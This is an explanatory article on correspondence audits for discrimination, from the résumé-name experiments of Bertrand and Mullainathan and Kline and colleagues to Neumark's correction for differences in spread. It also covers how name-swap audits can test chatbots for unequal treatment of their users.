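# Correspondence audits for discrimination and their use on chatbots that do not record who is asking

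## Unequal treatment, unequal outcomes and what a chatbot knows about its user

A correspondence audit is an experiment that tests for discrimination. Researchers send fictitious written applications to employers, landlords or other decision-makers and compare the replies. The applications are alike except for a randomly assigned signal of group membership, usually a name. The best-known example is Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan's 2004 résumé experiment, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* Researchers have since applied the method to chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT that answer written requests using a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. They send the chatbot a request, change the name of the person asking, and send it again. Chatbot operators seldom know their users' race or sex, and the method seems to get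 around this because researchers can invent the users.

Suppose two people ask a chatbot, in the same words, what salary to request for the same project manager's job in Chicago, and it suggests $95,000 to Emily and $90,000 to Lakisha. To know whether Lakisha's name caused the $5,000 gap, one would need the answer the chatbot would have given to her request if only the name had been different. Ordinary use never supplies that answer, and the gap could have other causes. Lakisha may have mentioned last week that she has only two years' experience. The operator may have updated the model between the two conversations. The chatbot also chooses its words partly at random, so it might have given Emily $90,000 if she had asked again. An experimenter can deal with all of these possibilities by sending the identical text many times with only the name changed, which is called a name swap.

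### Disparate treatment and group gaps

Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. For a chatbot, it can be measured as the causal effect of a group signal on the response. Y(a) is the figure the chatbot would give to a request with a signal of group A, and Y(b) is the figure it would give to the same request with a signal of group B instead. Disparate treatment is the average of Y(a) − Y(b) over a set of requests. A group gap is the average figure that members of group A actually receive minus the average that members of group B actually receive, whatever the cause.

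Unequal treatment and unequal outcomes can each occur without the other. As an example, two hypothetical chatbots each have 100 users per group, who ask about either engineering or administrative jobs. Every user's name indicates their group.

| | Chatbot 1 | Chatbot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Figure for an engineering job, A's name / B's name | $100,000 / $100,000 | $100,000 / $92,000 |
| Figure for an administrative job, A's name / B's name | $60,000 / $60,000 | $60,000 / $52,000 |
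| Group A users who ask about engineering | 70 | 50 |
| Group B users who ask about engineering | 30 | 70 |
| Average figure, group A | $88,000 | $80,000 |
| Average figure, group B | $72,000 | $80,000 |
| Group gap | $16,000 | $0 |
| Effect of swapping the name | $0 | $8,000 |

Chatbot 1 ignores names, but group A receives figures that average $16,000 higher because its members ask about better-paid jobs. Chatbot 2 subtracts $8,000 from every answer to a user from group B. Comparing the groups' averages would not reveal this, because group B's users ask about engineering more often and the two differences cancel.

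The arithmetic behind the table splits any gap into two parts:

gap = {E[Y(a) | A] − E[Y(a) | B]} + {E[Y(a) | B] − E[Y(b) | B]}

Here E[Y(a) | B] is the average that group B's requests would have received under group A's names. The first bracket measures the difference due to what the groups ask, and the second measures the effect of the names on the answers to group B's requests. For Chatbot 1 the two parts are $16,000 and zero; for Chatbot 2 they are −$8,000 and $8,000. A name swap is designed to measure only the second part. Leaving out the first is an advantage when testing whether the chatbot treats people differently, but it is a serious omission if the concern is that one group gets worse advice for any reason.

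American law makes a similar distinction. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate against a person "because of" race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In law, disparate treatment means intentional discrimination of this kind, whereas the causal definition above does not depend on intent. Disparate impact is liability for a practice that is neutral on its face but falls more heavily on one group. The Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a case about diploma and test requirements with no significant relation to job performance. A gap in outcomes is not enough to establish liability. According to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the claimant must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer may answer that the practice is job-related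 and consistent with business necessity, and the claimant may reply that the employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate impact. Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 directed them to drop it from guidance, regulation and enforcement, according to the National Consumer Law Center. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's hiring guidelines were unconstitutional because they push employers into race-based decisions. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had already removed disparate impact from its credit rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate impact in August, but it will still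 pursue disparate treatment in credit, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement*. The FTC also ruled out all discrimination claims under Section 5 of its founding act, a general consumer-protection provision that is probably the federal rule that comes closest to applying to a consumer chatbot.

The statute remains in force, and neither an agency nor the president can repeal it, according to American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. Private and state-law claims also survive the June opinion, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). In October 2026 the Supreme Court took up the related question of whether people who say a race-neutral policy targeted them must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination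 (Balingit, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*). For now, then, federal enforcers give more weight to evidence of differential treatment than to evidence of unequal outcomes.

### Recorded, inferred or suggested

Information about a user's group can come from three sources. The operator may record it, for instance by asking on a sign-up form. An auditor may estimate it afterwards from other records, which is called proxy inference. The standard American method for race, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), uses surname and address. Or the conversation may contain cues, such as a name or a dialect, that affect the model's answer.

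People use the word "inferred" for both the auditor's estimate and the model's response, which causes confusion. The auditor estimates a user's group after the chatbot has answered, so the estimate cannot have changed the answers. A wrong estimate puts the user in the wrong group in the analysis. The model responds to cues during the conversation, and that response may cause the difference in its answers. Suppose a white woman called Heather takes her husband's surname, Garcia. An auditor who works from surnames will give her a high probability of being Hispanic, but if the chatbot has only her first name, "Garcia" cannot have influenced its answers. Her first name may still affect them, even if the model never classifies her, because certain names and certain kinds of advice appeared together in its training text.

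So a record differs from a cue, even when both contain the same word. A text chatbot computes each answer from a block of text that the operator's software assembles. A name in the company's billing records cannot affect an answer unless the software includes it in that block. Any name the software does include can affect every answer, even if nobody at the company ever looks at it.

Cues reach that block by several routes, so the model can have Lakisha's name even if she doesn't type it above the salary question. The most obvious route is the request itself, since users paste in résumés, sign the emails they want polished, and mention a pregnancy or a church. ChatGPT can also remember a name between conversations unless the user has switched the feature off, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), which compared replies to the same requests under different names. Many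 chatbots let users write custom instructions describing themselves and the kind of answers they like, which the software adds to later conversations. Finally, the block can include previous turns of the current conversation and, in some products, material from old ones.

Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, sort the cues a chatbot receives about a user's identity by how openly they disclose it. At one end are names and other surface markers, which often signal several things together; in Chile, "María Quispe" suggests both an ethnicity and a social class. Writing style and dialect form a second type, which no user can avoid. At the other end are explicit statements such as "I am gay". A chatbot with long-term memory can store all of these, so a cue the user gave once may keep shaping answers for months.

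Some cues about a user are also relevant to the advice. Abeliuk and colleagues give the example of a user who mentions being "VP of Strategy at a consulting firm". The phrase signals high status, but a sensible adviser would also want to know it before naming a salary, so if the chatbot suggests a higher figure to that user, this is no evidence of disparate treatment. A name is a better cue for an audit because it has no obvious bearing on what a project manager in Chicago should earn.

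### Fairness to the user and fairness to someone else

Most research on bias in language models has examined how they judge people who are not in the conversation. For example, a researcher gives the model résumés or a loan file, as a recruiter or bank might, and checks whether the applicant's group changes the decision. OpenAI calls this third-person fairness and distinguishes it from first-person fairness, which concerns the person who is typing. It notes that people use chatbots for things like résumé help and entertainment tips, which differ greatly from résumé screening and credit scoring. The same name can be used to test either kind of fairness. Asking a model to "rank these candidates" when one is named Lakisha tests third-person fairness, while telling it "My name is Lakisha, what should I ask for?" tests first-person fairness.

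A good score on one does not guarantee a good score on the other. Abeliuk and colleagues observe that a model might never recommend against a Black applicant and still give vaguer career guidance to users whose messages suggest low status. Differences in hiring decisions are easy to count because each decision is a yes or a no. Advice can be more hedged, less technical or offer fewer options, and deciding which version is worse takes some judgment. A suggested salary is one of the few numerical first-person outcomes.

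Their own experiment tested for first-person differences by sending three models requests for advice in Spanish, covering nine subject areas. Each request opened with a name that Chileans associate with a particular gender or social class. Across all the areas combined, the effects were small and mostly not statistically significant, but employment was the exception. GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, wrote in a more positive tone to users with high-status names, by 0.48 standard deviations, and a second language model that graded the answers rated those users' advice as somewhat more helpful (0.26). Qwen-2.5, a small Chinese model, was more positive to users with low-status names, by 0.37. The newer Qwen-3.6 showed no significant difference in tone. With so many areas, models and measures, a few such results could occur by chance, and the study did not correct for all of these comparisons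 jointly. The results are fair evidence that a name can change advice about work, but poor evidence for any general rule about whom chatbots favour.

An employer that wants to know whether it hires fewer women can usually check its personnel files. A chatbot operator generally has no such records. A chatbot can answer a question about salaries without a record of the user's race or sex, and a company that started asking would hold sensitive data tied to very private conversations. Abeliuk and colleagues note that the large public collections of chatbot conversations also lack demographic labels, and that gathering them raises problems of consent and re-identification, the risk that someone could work out who a supposedly anonymous user is. One exception is PRISM, a dataset that pairs conversations with information about the participants, but it covers only people who took part in a study.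 For ordinary users, nobody can directly compute the gap between groups. A name swap avoids this problem because the experimenter assigns the name and so knows which cue each request carried.

### Why one pair of answers proves nothing

At each step of writing an answer, a language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same request can therefore produce different answers on different runs. If the question yields $90,000 on 60% of runs and $95,000 on the other 40%, whoever asks it, the chance that Emily gets the higher figure and Lakisha the lower one is 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%. The opposite result is just as likely, so about 48% of such pairs will differ even though the names have no effect.

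A single pair of answers, whether equal or unequal, therefore cannot show whether a chatbot responds to names. An auditor first has to run the identical request repeatedly to measure how much the answers vary on their own, which is the noise floor, and then test whether changing the name changes them by more than that. Abeliuk and colleagues used a setting called temperature zero, which makes the software choose the most likely piece of text at every step. This removes most of the randomness, but the auditor then sees only one of the answers that ordinary users might get.

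## How a correspondence audit works and what it estimates

### From actors to letters

The earliest field experiments on discrimination sent people to apply in person. In 1966 the British research institute Political and Economic Planning hired professional actors to seek the same jobs across England. Each team had a Black or Asian actor, a white immigrant and a white English actor, so that the researchers could separate reactions to colour from reactions to foreigners. *Field Experiments of Discrimination in the Market Place* (Riach and Rich, 2002) lists 30 usable comparisons between how employers treated the English actor and the Black or Asian actor. The employer favoured the English actor in 27 of them and the Black or Asian actor in none. The researchers deliberately included firms that immigrants had accused of discriminating, so this 90% rate does not describe English employers in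 general.

An in-person audit needs two testers who differ only in race, which training cannot guarantee. Bertrand and Mullainathan point out in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* that researchers match testers on height, weight, age, dialect, clothes and hairstyle and coach them for days, yet an employer may still prefer one for some other reason. Testers are also expensive, so a study can afford only a few pairs, and one badly matched pair can easily determine the result.

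The testers usually also know the purpose of the study. In one American audit, the first day of training included an introduction to employment discrimination. A tester who expects a rejection may unintentionally come across as less keen. How often this distorts results is unclear. When the economist Ian Ayres tested car dealers, testers who knew the purpose and testers who did not got similar results, according to Riach and Rich's encyclopedia entry *Correspondence Tests*.

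In 1969 Roger Jowell and Patricia Prescott-Clarke replaced the testers with letters. They answered advertisements for white-collar jobs in four parts of England with pairs of applications that matched in qualifications and experience. One letter came from a white British-born applicant, such as John or Mary Robinson. The other came from an Asian applicant such as Santokh Singh, a West Indian such as Errol Gardiner, a Cypriot or an Australian. The two letters in a pair could not be identical, or employers would have noticed, so the researchers regularly swapped the two styles of letter between the candidates. Riach and Rich give the results:

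| Applicant paired with a British-born white applicant | Pairs with at least one invitation | Both invited | Only the British-born applicant invited | Only the other applicant invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 26 | 11 | 14 | 1 |
| West Indian | 27 | 22 | 4 | 1 |
| Cypriot | 26 | 21 | 4 | 1 |
| Australian | 27 | 26 | 1 | 0 |

If employers had been equally likely to prefer either applicant, a split as uneven as 14 to 1 would occur about once in a thousand times. The experiment was small, but it is strong evidence that these employers treated the Asian applicants worse. It is weaker evidence about the effect of names, because the immigrants' applications also gave a date of arrival in Britain and a primary school abroad, so employers may have been reacting to recent immigration. *Racial discrimination in Britain, 1969-2017*, a review of the British experiments, found an enduring pattern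 of modest discrimination against white minorities, which is consistent with the small penalty for Cypriots.

The table leaves out six Asian pairs in which the employer invited nobody. Riach and Rich defend leaving out such pairs, arguing that an employer who rejects both applicants may never have considered race. On their measure, net discrimination against Asians was (14 − 1)/26, or 50%. The Urban Institute, which ran several of the American in-person audits, counts a double rejection as equal treatment, which would lower the figure to 13/32, or 41%. Both figures are valid, but the first covers only pairs in which at least one applicant was invited, while the second covers all pairs. The gap between the two measures grows when most applications fail.

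### Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment

Bertrand and Mullainathan first built a bank of résumés from real ones that had been posted on two job-search websites more than six months earlier. They removed the names and contact details, then adapted the Boston résumés for Chicago and the Chicago ones for Boston by replacing schools and past employers with local equivalents. This kept the résumés realistic without sending out any actual job seeker's history.

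Before assigning names, the researchers sorted the résumés into higher and lower quality. To widen the difference, they added a few features to the better ones, such as volunteering, computer skills, a foreign language, an honour or a certificate. They never added all of these to the same résumé, because that might have made the applicant look overqualified.

The names came from the birth certificates of babies born in Massachusetts between 1974 and 1979. The researchers looked for first names that were far more common in one racial group than in the other. For each name, they then asked 30 people in public places in Chicago to guess the race of someone with that name, and they discarded names that failed this check. Maurice and Jerome, for instance, were distinctively Black names in the birth records, but many respondents did not recognise them as Black names.

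From July 2001 to May 2002, the team answered advertisements in the Sunday editions of *The Boston Globe* and *The Chicago Tribune* for jobs in sales, administrative support, clerical work and customer service. For each advertisement, they usually chose four suitable résumés, two better and two weaker. They gave Black names to one of each, picked at random, and white names to the other two. They also assigned postal addresses at random. Each combination of race, sex, city and résumé quality had its own voicemail number to help match messages to résumés. They counted a callback when an employer phoned or emailed to offer an interview. They sent 4,870 résumés in response to more than 1,300 advertisements.

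| Callback rate | White names | Black names | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All résumés | 9.65% | 6.45% | 3.20 |
| Lower-quality résumés | 8.50% | 6.19% | 2.31 |
| Higher-quality résumés | 10.79% | 6.70% | 4.09 |

Résumés with white names received about one callback for every 10 sent, compared with about one for every 15 for résumés with Black names. An extra year of work experience raised the chance of a callback by 0.4 percentage points, so having a white name rather than a Black one helped about as much as eight more years of experience.

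Better résumés raised the callback rate by 2.29 percentage points for applicants with white names and by 0.51 points for applicants with Black names. The difference between these gains is 1.78 points, but this estimate is imprecise. If each résumé counts as an independent trial, its standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about 1.6 points. Bertrand and Mullainathan emphasize the difference because one might expect good credentials to reassure an employer who doubts Black applicants' skills.

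They also tried a less subjective ranking, using a third of the résumés to work out which features predicted callbacks and then ranking the rest by those features. The better half had a callback rate 6.42 points higher than the weaker half under white names and 3.23 points higher under Black names. The difference is in the same direction as before, but its standard error is still about 2 points, so a smaller reward for quality under Black names is likely but not certain. This difference matters here because a later correction for a possible flaw in the whole method relies on it.

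### What the callback gap estimates

The estimand, the exact quantity a study is meant to estimate, is easy to write for this design. Y(a) and Y(b) are again the responses to the same text under two names, here a white name and a Black name, with 1 for a callback and 0 for none. The estimand is the average of the difference over all the résumés and advertisements in the experiment:

Δ = E[Y(a) − Y(b)] = E[Y(a)] − E[Y(b)]

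Each employer saw a given résumé under only one name, but random assignment makes up for this on average. Chance alone decided which résumés carried white names, so those résumés had the same expected quality, addresses and formatting as the others. Their callback rate is therefore an unbiased estimate of E[Y(a)], and the rate for the résumés with Black names is an unbiased estimate of E[Y(b)]. With 2,435 résumés in each group, the calculation is

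235/2,435 − 157/2,435 = 9.65% − 6.45% = 3.20 percentage points.

The standard error is about 0.8 points, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 1.7 to 4.7 points. Both groups have the same résumés, so the first part of the earlier decomposition is zero by design and only disparate treatment remains.

The estimate is an average over particular names, résumés, employers and outcomes, and it may not hold for others. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge these limits. They measured interviews, not job offers or wages. They answered newspaper advertisements, although many people find work through friends and relatives. They used distinctively Black names, which many Black Americans do not have. Some employers may not have noticed the names, which may also suggest social class. A Black applicant named Michael Johnson might face a smaller penalty when employers read his résumé and a larger one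 at the interview.

An average also doesn't show how the effect varies among employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan counted outcomes by advertisement and found that 1,103 employers called nobody back. Of the 220 who called at least one applicant, 63 treated the two groups equally, 111 favoured white names and 46 favoured Black names. The excess of employers favouring white names is 30% of those 220 but only 5% of all the advertisements, so the disputed choice of whether to include double rejections changes the figure sixfold.

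An employer who picks one good résumé out of four at random will sometimes pick one with a Black name, so we can't conclude that 46 employers prefer Black applicants. With at most four résumés per employer, the experiment can show that employers as a whole respond to names, but it provides very little evidence about any one of them.

### Finding the employers that discriminate

Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, argues that the level of discrimination in a labour market depends on the marginal firm, the last one Black workers need to turn to for jobs, and not on the average employer. If only some firms discriminate, Black workers can look for jobs at the others. Whether they can avoid discrimination this way depends on how concentrated it is, which researchers can measure only by sending repeated applications to the same firms.

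Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 large companies, most of them in the Fortune 500. They aimed for 125 entry-level jobs per company, each in a different county, and eight applications per job. They sent the applications in pairs, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name, and waited a day or two between pairs to avoid suspicion. Employers contacted 25.1% of the white applicants and 23.0% of the Black applicants within 30 days. Adjusting for other features of the applications left the gap at 2.1 percentage points.

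This gap is much smaller than Bertrand and Mullainathan's in relative terms. White applicants were about 9% more likely to hear back, compared with 50% in the earlier experiment. The two results are closer in percentage points, at 2.1 and 3.2. Employers contacted Kline and colleagues' applicants far more often overall, so the same number of points is a smaller fraction of the contact rate. Very large companies may also discriminate less, as a Canadian experiment suggests.

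#### Why one firm needs so many applications

The standard error on the overall gap was 0.17 points. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of applications, so it would typically be about 1.5 points for a single company, which was planned to receive 1,000. A company with a true gap of 2.1 points would then appear to favour Black applicants in about one audit in eleven. An auditor would need to send that company more than 4,000 applications to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm.

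These figures would be worse without the paired design. Some jobs attract few applicants and the employer contacts nearly everyone, while others are already filled. Sending applications with both kinds of name to the same job cancels much of this variation. If every application had gone to a different job, the standard error on the overall gap would have been about 0.3 points instead of 0.17. A name swap has the same advantage, because the request is equally difficult under both names.

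Chance error also makes companies look more different from each other than they are. Even if all 108 had the same true gap, their estimated gaps would vary. Kline and colleagues subtract this extra variation:

variance of true gaps ≈ variance of estimated gaps − average squared standard error

Suppose the estimated gaps have a standard deviation of 2.5 points and the typical standard error is 1.6. The corrected standard deviation is √(2.5² − 1.6²), or about 1.9. The study's corrected result for race was also about 1.9, so the standard deviation across companies was almost as large as the average gap. As a check, the researchers compared each company's gaps in different rounds of the experiment and in different states. Chance errors in separate samples are unrelated, so a company's gaps should agree only if the company has a lasting tendency. These comparisons gave standard deviations of 1.7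 and 1.8 points, which is good evidence that the differences between companies are real and stable.

Men and women were almost exactly equally likely to hear back overall, so an experiment that measured only the average gap would have found no sex discrimination. But the gap varied between companies with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, which was larger than for race. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women, and these differences cancelled out in the average.

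#### How they identified 23 companies

Testing 108 companies one by one would produce false alarms. If none of them discriminated and the auditor flagged every company whose result had less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, the auditor would wrongly flag about five. Kline and colleagues instead controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of mistakes among the companies flagged.

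The calculation starts with a p-value for each company, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the company did not discriminate. Together, the p-values can also be used to estimate how many companies have no gap, because p-values from such companies spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those from discriminating companies bunch near 0. If the pattern suggested that half of the 108 companies have no gap, a cut-off of 0.02 would catch about 1.1 of those 54 companies by mistake (54 × 0.02). If 23 companies in total fell below the cut-off, the expected share of mistakes would be 1.1/23, just under 5%.

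Kline and colleagues used a method of this kind to flag 23 companies for discriminating against Black applicants, with a false discovery rate of 5%. At least 22 of the 23 should have a real gap, although the method doesn't identify which one might not. The flagged companies were most overrepresented in the car trade, general merchandise and restaurants, and accounted for nearly 40% of the contacts that Black applicants lost in the experiment. For sex, the same approach flagged one company for discriminating against men and none for discriminating against women, even though the gap between men and women varied more across companies than the racial gap did.

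Discrimination in this sample is thus concentrated enough for a regulator to target, which gives some support to Heckman's complaint about averages. But Black workers may not be able to avoid it easily, because the data are consistent with all 108 companies favouring white names at least slightly, and job seekers don't know which companies discriminate most.

### Heckman and Siegelman's objection

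James Heckman and Peter Siegelman made a more damaging criticism in 1993. They argued that an audit can find discrimination where there is none, or miss it where it exists, even if the applications are perfectly matched and employers think the two groups are equally good on average. Neumark (2012) explains the argument in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* using a threshold model, in which an employer calls back anyone who seems to meet a set standard.

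An application shows part of a candidate's quality. Let s be that visible part, measured as a distance above or below the bar. The rest, u, is invisible on paper, like reliability or charm. Suppose u averages zero in both groups and follows a bell curve, but with a different spread σ in each. Let γ be the amount by which the employer marks down a Black candidate, so γ is zero without discrimination of the ordinary kind and negative with it. The employer calls back a white candidate if s + u > 0 and a Black candidate if s + γ + u > 0. The probability of a callback is

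Φ(s/σ) for a white candidate and Φ((s + γ)/σ) for a Black candidate,

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z and σ is the spread in the candidate's own group.

In the next example, γ is zero, so the employer marks nobody down, and the spread is 1 for one group and 1.5 for the other, the values in one of Neumark's simulations.

| Visible quality of the application | Callback rate, spread of 1 | Callback rate, spread of 1.5 |
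|---|---|---|
| One unit below the bar | 15.9% | 25.2% |
| One unit above the bar | 84.1% | 74.8% |

A weak application succeeds only if the invisible part is unusually good, and a strong one fails only if that part is unusually bad. Both extremes are more common in the group with the wider spread. So if white candidates have the wider spread, researchers who send out weak résumés will find a gap of 9.3 points in favour of white names. If they send out strong résumés, they will find a gap of 9.3 points in favour of Black names, even though the employer behaves the same way.

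Employers reading a fictitious résumé never see u, because the applicant does not exist. Taken literally, the model implies that all employers with the same bar should make the same decision about the same application. Neumark therefore assumes that firms differ at random in how much weight they give u, or that employers make random errors when guessing it. The model is a simplified account of how employers think, and nobody can check its main assumption directly.

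Riach and Rich judged the objection "not proven" because Heckman and Siegelman gave no example of an invisible quality that could produce the observed results. They asked, for instance, why women would face discrimination when applying for jobs as computer analyst programmers but not as computer programmers. This is a reasonable demand for evidence, but it does not rebut the algebra. The objection requires only a difference between the groups in the spread of invisible qualities, and a résumé study that uses a single level of quality cannot rule that out.

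#### Is a difference caused by spread still discrimination?

Even if the objection is right, the callback gap is still an unbiased estimate of Δ, because random assignment guarantees that the names caused the difference in responses to those résumés. The dispute is over whether the gap measures γ, the markdown, and whether it would appear with other résumés.

Neumark gives two reasons for caring about γ. First, to Neumark's knowledge, legal writers have not treated assumptions about a group's spread as discrimination. Second, γ should carry over to real applicants, whereas the effect of spread depends on how strong the researchers made their résumés. The second reason is better, because a gap that can change direction when the résumés improve is a poor guide to how a firm treats real applicants.

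The legal reason is more doubtful. An employer who calls Greg and not Jamal because white applicants seem more variable has still treated them differently because of race. *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?* (Neumark and Rich, 2016) quotes a federal regulation that requires employers to judge people on individual capacities and not on characteristics "generally attributed to the group". A group's variability seems to be such a characteristic. Kline and colleagues aimed to measure disparate treatment "however motivated". A gap due to differences in variability counts as disparate treatment under the causal definition used for chatbots above, but only for applications of the quality tested.

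### Neumark's correction

Neumark found that researchers can separate γ from a difference in spread if the résumés in the experiment vary in quality. When invisible qualities vary widely, they decide more cases, so each visible qualification has less effect on the chance of a callback. The group whose callback rate responds less to qualifications must therefore have the wider spread.

The callback rates in the last table can serve as an example, with the group whose spread is 1 as the reference. On the bell curve, its callback rates of 15.9% and 84.1% correspond to scores of −1 and +1, a gain of 2 units for the stronger application. The other group's rates, 25.2% and 74.8%, correspond to −0.67 and +0.67, a gain of 1.33. The relative spread is 2 divided by 1.33, or 1.5. Multiplying the second group's scores by 1.5 gives −1 and +1, the same as the reference group's, so γ is zero. If the employer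 had marked the second group down by half a unit, the rescaled scores would have been −1.5 and +0.5.

With real data, Neumark estimates all of this at once using a heteroskedastic probit, a model of yes-or-no outcomes that allows the spread to differ between groups. The model estimates each qualification's effect as β for white applicants, whose spread is set to 1, and as β/σ for Black applicants. Dividing the first effect by the second gives σ, and the remaining difference between the groups gives γ.

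The correction assumes that β is the same for both groups, meaning that employers value a qualification equally whoever has it. This could easily be false. An employer might distrust a Black applicant's honours, or assume they came from a weaker school. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that résumé quality helped applicants with Black names less, which could reflect either distrust of their credentials or a wider spread, and the correction attributes it to the wider spread.

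Neumark offers a partial test of the assumption that qualifications count for less only because of spread. If the assumption is right, the effects of experience, honours and computer skills should all shrink by the same proportion, so clearly different proportions would show that it is wrong. Equal proportions would not prove it right, because an employer who discounted every credential on a Black applicant's résumé by a quarter would also produce them. The method also assumes a fixed bar and a bell-shaped distribution of invisible quality.

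#### Results on real data

When Neumark applied the correction to Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumés, the estimated discrimination increased. The ordinary estimate was a penalty of 3.0 points for Black names. The corrected estimate of the markdown's effect ranged from 5.4 to 8.6 points, depending on which applicants and control variables Neumark included. The spread was estimated to be 15% to 37% wider for Black applicants than for white applicants, which would have partly hidden the markdown if the résumés were fairly weak. But these figures are uncertain, because the standard errors were about 4 points and the difference in spread was not statistically significant in any version. The safest conclusion is that Heckman and Siegelman's objection does not explain away Bertrand and Mullainathan's result.

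Neumark and Rich then looked for other experiments that had varied the applicants' quality and found nine with usable data, including Bertrand and Mullainathan's. Five were about jobs and four were about rental housing. The table shows some of the job results, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Applicants and country | Ordinary estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
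| Turkish names, Belgium | −8.2 (3.4) | +4.4 (6.8) |
| Middle Eastern names, Sweden | −9.5 (0.9) | −10.2 (2.3) |
| Chinese applicants, Canada | −5.3 (0.7) | −13.1 (4.6) |
| Pakistani applicants, Canada | −7.3 (0.9) | −7.6 (7.8) |
| British applicants, Canada | −3.1 (1.1) | +3.1 (4.5) |
| Black names, United States | −3.0 (0.6) | −7.0 (4.0) |

All 12 ordinary estimates for jobs showed discrimination, but only six still did after correction. Those six include the American result, which is significant only at the looser 10% level. The housing estimates all still showed discrimination after correction.

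Six estimates lost significance, but this does not show that half of the job findings were false. Three of the six changed sign and three remained negative. The Pakistani estimate barely changed, but its standard error grew more than eightfold because the correction requires much more information from the same data. The Belgian result is the strongest reason for caution, because the correction put the spread for Turkish applicants at only half that for native applicants, and the evidence of a markdown disappeared. Neumark and Rich sensibly recommend that future experiments deliberately vary applicants' quality, which takes little extra effort and lets researchers check for the problem.

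### When the decision-maker is a language model

Neumark's model describes employers, and applying it to language models is an inference from the algebra, not an experimental result. The problem would arise only if the outcome had a cut-off and the name changed how strongly the outcome depended on the rest of the text.

Cut-offs are obvious when a model screens résumés, and language-model audits that reuse the résumé design often have one. They also occur in ordinary advice. "Should I ask for $100,000?" is a yes-or-no question, and a model may either help with a request or refuse it. Researchers can also introduce a cut-off themselves, for example by sorting free-text answers into encouraging and discouraging ones.

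An audit's result can depend on which qualifications it tests, even if the model infers nothing about qualities the prompt leaves out. This can happen when qualifications change the odds of a yes more under one name than under another, perhaps because people who wrote the training text took some applicants' credentials more seriously. Suppose that raising the stated experience from two years to ten increases the chance of a yes from 16% to 84% for Emily but only from 25% to 75% for Lakisha. An auditor who tested only two years of experience would report that the model favours Lakisha, while one who tested only ten would report that it favours Emily. Repeating each prompt thousands of times would make both findings more precise but would not resolve the contradiction.

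An open question such as "What salary should I ask for?" is less exposed to this problem than "Should I ask for $100,000?" Neumark notes that the problem is simpler when the outcome is continuous, as with price quotes for cars. If the suggested salary is the visible part plus the markdown plus random variation that averages zero, then the average difference between names is the markdown, however wide the variation. That difference could still depend on experience, if each extra year adds $3,000 for Emily and $2,000 for Lakisha, but this would be a real difference in how experience affects the model's suggestions rather than a distortion caused by a cut-off.

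For yes-or-no outcomes, the remedy is to vary the qualifications and report the gap at each level. This is much easier with a chatbot than with an employer, who would soon notice 50 similar résumés. To describe how a model treats its users overall, the auditor also needs a realistic mix of levels. Neumark and Rich observe that the bias in their model would vanish if the applications in a study matched the range of quality among those employers receive. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be a set of prompts that resembles what its users ask.

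## What changing a name changes

Swapping the name in a request does not change anyone's race or sex. To conclude from a swap that a chatbot treats Black and white users differently, an auditor needs two further conditions to hold. The chatbot must associate the name with the intended group, and it must not be reacting to something else about the name, such as the social class it suggests or an unfamiliar spelling. Randomly assigning names shows that the name caused the difference in the replies, but it does not guarantee either condition or show which feature of the name was responsible.

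### Recognising the signal

Readers who miss the signal make the measured gap smaller. If they treat applicants they can't place as white, then

measured gap = full gap × (share who read the Black name as Black − share who read the white name as Black)

Suppose employers' callback rate is 4 percentage points lower for applicants they believe to be Black. If 75% of employers read Lakisha as a Black name and 5% read Emily as one, the measured gap will be 4 × 0.70, or 2.8 points. If adding a typically Black surname to Lakisha raised the 75% to 80%, the measured gap would be 3 points.

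Researchers often begin with birth records, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did. Aisha was 209 times as common among Black babies in Massachusetts as among white ones, and Leroy 44.5 times. *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013), a study of the advertisements that appear when someone searches for a person's name, also required a significant number of people to have the name, because a high ratio is little use if hardly anyone does. Among surnames, about 90% of Americans called Washington are Black, compared with 75% of those called Jefferson (Wasow and Sen, *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, 2025).

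Records of who has a name don't show how readers perceive it. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's street survey, everyone identified Latonya and Tamika as Black names, but only about two-thirds identified Neil and Brendan as white ones. Researchers no longer need to run such a survey for every experiment. *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) provides ratings of perceived race for 1,000 first names and 21 surnames, and ratings of 26 social and personal characteristics for 336 first names. Researchers can use these ratings to look for names that differ in perceived race but not much else.

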